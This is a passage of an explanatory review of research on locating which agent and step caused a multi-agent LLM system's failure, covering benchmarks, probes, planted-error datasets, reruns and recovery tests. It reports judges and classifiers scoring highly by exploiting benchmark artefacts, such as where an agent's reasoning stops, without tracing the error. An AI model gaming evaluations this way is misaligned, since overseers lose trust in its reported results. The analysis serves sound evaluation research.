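| Qwen 7B | 30.2% | 12.7% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

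The best step accuracy is now 52.4% on short transcripts and 39.3% on long ones, a large improvement since 2025. On short transcripts, most of the gap between accuracy in naming the agent and accuracy in naming the step has closed. The ranking of the models is less certain, because they were tested on only 63 short and 28 long transcripts. On the long ones, Opus 4.8 named the correct step in just one more transcript than Opus 5.

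### What a model represents but does not report

Zheng and colleagues asked whether small models fail at this task because they lack the necessary information or because they don't use it when they answer. They recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each step. They then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, to give the faulty step the highest score.

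The probes did much better than the models' own answers. On the short transcripts, Qwen 7B reached at most 14.3% step accuracy with any of three prompting methods, while a probe reading the same model reached 47.6%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

A method called grafting was meant to close the gap. Some of a model's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier text to draw on, concentrate on the faulty step more often than others. Grafting takes a vote among these heads and strengthens the winning step's number in the heads that most influence the answer. With grafting, Qwen 7B's step accuracy on short transcripts rose to 30.2%. The best grafted models reached 38.1% on short transcripts and 28.6% on long ones, still below the best large models.

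The result shows that the models' internal states contain useful information about where the fault is, but saying that the models "know" where it is may be too strong. The probes learned from transcripts with the correct step marked, whereas the models answered without such training. A probe could therefore have learned where faults tend to occur in this collection. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* found that failures in hand-designed systems were heavily concentrated in the early steps, so a rule based only on a step's position might do fairly well. The improvement from grafting is better evidence that models can use the information, although the researchers also used labelled transcripts to choose which heads to use.

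### Benchmarks with planted errors

Expert labelling is slow, so other researchers plant errors in known locations. In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with successful team runs, with the agents' randomness set as low as possible. A second language model then altered an agent's instructions or replaced its output with a plausible mistake, such as an infinite loop in a program. Kong and colleagues kept the altered runs that failed, which gave them 9,533 labelled failures. The labels show which agents were faulty and which of 14 kinds of error they made, but not at which steps.

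A 14-billion-parameter model trained on other Aegis examples had the best F1 score for naming the faulty agents, 76.5%. It scored 35.8% before training, and the best commercial model without that training scored 42.0%. The trained model scored only 16.6% when it also had to name each agent's kind of error.

The training barely helped the model name the agent at fault in naturally occurring failures. On Who&When, its agent score rose only from 49.9% to 51.1%, while its score for naming the kind of error rose from 1.6% to 9.9%. A gain of 41 points on planted errors but only one on natural ones suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to Aegis, though Kong and colleagues present the Who&When results as strong generalization.

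Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined whether judges can score well on such benchmarks without tracing the error. On Aegis, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 50.0%, compared with 49.2% for a rule that blames every agent in the conversation. The rule's high recall made up for its many false accusations. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct sets of agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the rule 1.5%. Kong and colleagues had reported an F1 of 37.5% for GPT-4.1, so the two evaluations are not directly comparable.

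Xu and Gao found a different problem in *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failures with the faulty step labelled. *Who&When Pro* creates each failure by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then introducing one error. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that reads the words of one step at a time, without seeing the task or any other step. In 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game, the classifier found the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole transcript, found it in 58.8% of them.

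Many errors should be impossible to detect from a single step alone. In one run, the agent says it is ready to put down a book, and only an earlier step shows that it never found the book. The classifier may have picked up traces of how the errors were planted, or the mistakes may be plain enough in the faulty steps to recognize without the rest of the run. Xu and Gao could not separate these explanations.

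Xu and Gao found one clear artefact in these runs. The agent's written reasoning stops after the planted error. They trained judges on the transcripts, and these scored at least 99.7%. The scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, because the judges had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped.

A third benchmark, AFTraj, includes both planted and natural failures, and the results for each are very different.

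| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors | All 163 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Probe of a small model's internal state | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The one-turn classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because about two thirds of the failures are planted. Someone debugging real agents would be much better off with GPT-4.1. The kind of task may explain part of the difference, since every coding failure was planted. Still, a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a method can find natural ones.

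### When several steps share the fault

The decisive-error definition picks one step per failure, but experts often identify several. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced engineers to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 transcripts. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two and 56.1% by only one.

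Engineers can disagree about which step failed, partly because a task can have more than one good strategy. If an agent starts writing code before any agent has searched the web, an engineer who would have searched first sees a mistake, while another sees a reasonable approach. In and colleagues conclude that language models had looked bad at finding the failed step mainly because benchmarks counted reasonable answers as wrong. When they ranked steps by how many engineers had marked them, models reproduced the ranking much better than chance.

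That is a fair criticism of single labels, though the experiment doesn't show that every marked step was a valid answer. The engineers could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict reader and a lenient one would disagree even if they understood the failure the same way. Some disagreements could also have a right answer that only a rerun would reveal.

In other cases, no single step meets the definition. Suppose the right answer to the bottle question is 200 bottles at $0.10 each, or $20. One agent reports 150 bottles and another uses a price of $0.05, so the team answers $7.50. Correcting only the count gives $10, and correcting only the price gives $15. Both answers are still wrong, so neither mistake is decisive.

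If two mistakes are both necessary for a failure, the definition selects the earlier one. For example, an agent might report a wrong price and a checker might miss it. Correcting either step would save the task, but the definition selects the agent's step, even if an engineer would find the checker easier to improve. This is a convention, much like the choice of which stage to correct first in the two-stage example.

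*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) counts a step as contributing to a failure if it was wrong given what had happened so far, no later step corrected it, and it helped cause the failure. Several steps in the same run can meet this definition. The paper trains its method only on successful runs, so the method cannot learn the traces that planted errors leave. But someone still has to decide whether each mistake helped cause the failure, and that may not be clear from the transcript.

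### Why a transcript cannot settle the cause

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that someone reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. The paper cites a study of 150 runs, which found that agents often failed to verify their work even in runs that succeeded. A reader who found the same lapse in a failed run might easily blame the failure on it. Scores based on transcripts therefore show only correlation, as do SETA's scores for the railway system.

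The alternative is to restore the team to the moment before the suspected mistake, change only that step and let the agents continue. But a single rerun proves little, because language models and their tools can behave differently each time. If a team succeeds in three out of ten reruns with nothing changed, one success after a correction could easily be luck, while nine successes out of ten would be much better evidence that the correction helped.

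Restoring the earlier moment is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment at 24 points and continued from restored copies, using a fixed set of rules in place of a language model. The continued runs always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the environment's tools randomly failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when the failure rate was 20%.

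The saved state omitted the program's position in its random number sequence, so tools failed at different moments in the copies. When the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original. The mismatches never changed the final result in this experiment, so we don't know how much they would matter with real agents. But an engineer could mistake such a mismatch for the effect of a correction.

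Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several methods that rerun agents, including the one behind *Who&When Pro*, but found no report of how faithfully any method's reruns reproduce the original. They also describe a substitution test on agents that fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correctly repaired code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier repairs. The test attributes 48% of the later failures to the state the agents had inherited. Someone who read only the part of the transcript about the later bug could easily blame the wrong repair.

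### Faults in the tools, the task or the test

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, and concluded that many apparent failures of the model start elsewhere in the system. The cause can be the software that runs the agent, its environment, or the way the task or its tests were written. Records kept for each component can also miss faults that arise where components meet.

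A search based only on outcomes can identify a correct step as the error when the test doesn't match the user's request. Suppose a user asks for prices including tax, but the test compares the answer with a list of prices before tax. An agent that adds the tax fails the test. It would pass without the tax, so the search would identify adding the tax as the error, even though the user asked for it.

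People can often tell these cases apart when they look for them. *Verifying the Verifiers* asked annotators whether failures on a software benchmark came from the agent or from a defect in the task. It measured agreement with kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who agree on 90% of cases, when they would agree on 82% by chance, have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The annotators reached 0.929. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests in a sandbox, reached 0.833 against the human labels. Weaker judges too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task.

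The engineers who marked individual steps for In and colleagues agreed with each other much less than this. The two studies used different tasks and measures, but the contrast suggests that people agree more easily on the broad source of a failure than on the exact step.

### Whether a correct diagnosis helps agents recover

Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-MFA*, tested both diagnosing failures and using the diagnoses. They collected 270 failed runs by agents that operate computers through the screen or act in simulated homes. These agents work alone, but finding the failed step in their transcripts is a similar problem. In one run, an agent misread a grade of B on a worksheet as an A at step 26. It then applied a 100% allowance instead of 80% at step 75 and entered an inflated amount at step 83.

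Judges had to find the first error that mattered, classify it, cite evidence and trace its consequences. Each task has its own score out of 100, with partial credit, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the source of the failure | 41.1 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Classify the error | 35.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Support the diagnosis with evidence | 75.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
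| Trace the consequences | 40.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

All of these scores came from judges with tools for searching the records. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest combined score, 45.5. Its score of 40.6 for tracing consequences overstates how well it did, because about 34 of those points came from links that a grader considered well supported. When Zhao and colleagues compared its answers with those of human annotators, its F1 was only 15.0% for events and 2.9% for the connections between them. The model could give a convincing account of how an error had spread without matching the annotators' account. GPT-5.6 Sol also helped to grade the explanations, though without being shown which model had written each one.

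In the recovery test, Zhao and colleagues gave agents the correct diagnosis instead of relying on the weak ones. Five models each resumed all 270 runs just before the error. They succeeded in 30.9% of attempts with a brief diagnosis, which named the error and its type, and in 31.9% with a detailed one, which added evidence and consequences. The difference, 14 attempts out of 1,350, could be due to chance.

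The extra detail seemed to help more when verifying the diagnosis required seeing the images. The success rate on those runs rose from 32.8% to 35.3%, while on the others it fell from 28.6% to 28.0%. Adding evidence alone worked slightly better than adding evidence and consequences. Every version of the feedback included the correct error, so the test can't measure how many agents would have recovered simply by trying again.

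About two thirds of the attempts failed even with the correct diagnosis, so a failed repair doesn't show that the diagnosis was wrong. One agent had originally picked up a plate instead of a plum, and it ignored the diagnosis and moved the plate again. Another had repeatedly looked for a can in the wrong place. After the diagnosis it found the can but made a new mistake, putting it in a drawer instead of on the counter.

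Some evidence for teams is more encouraging. *AgenTracer* trained a small model to find faults, using both planted errors and reruns with corrected steps. The model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Its feedback also improved existing multi-agent systems' performance by 4.8% to 14.2%. These gains show that the feedback was useful, but they don't establish that every step the model blamed had caused a failure.

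### One agent or several

None of these studies tests whether people or models find errors more easily in a team's work than in a single agent's work on the same tasks. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind, so we can't say whether dividing a task among agents makes its failures easier to locate. Comparing scores on Who&When and Fine-MFA wouldn't tell us, because their tasks, transcripts and scoring all differ.

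*ReCast* (2026) reports that *Who&When Pro* includes both single-agent and multi-agent runs, which provide some of the material for a comparison. A fair test would also need to give single agents and teams the same tasks and the same underlying model, plant equivalent errors, and check that the errors left no traces of the kind that Xu and Gao found.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment with maths and logic problems in which researchers showed a model the same wrong claim, worded identically, either as its own earlier thought or as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. The model openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. Agents in a team might therefore catch each other's mistakes more readily than their own. But a team can fail in ways that a single agent cannot, such as choosing the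 wrong member for a task or withholding information that another member needs.
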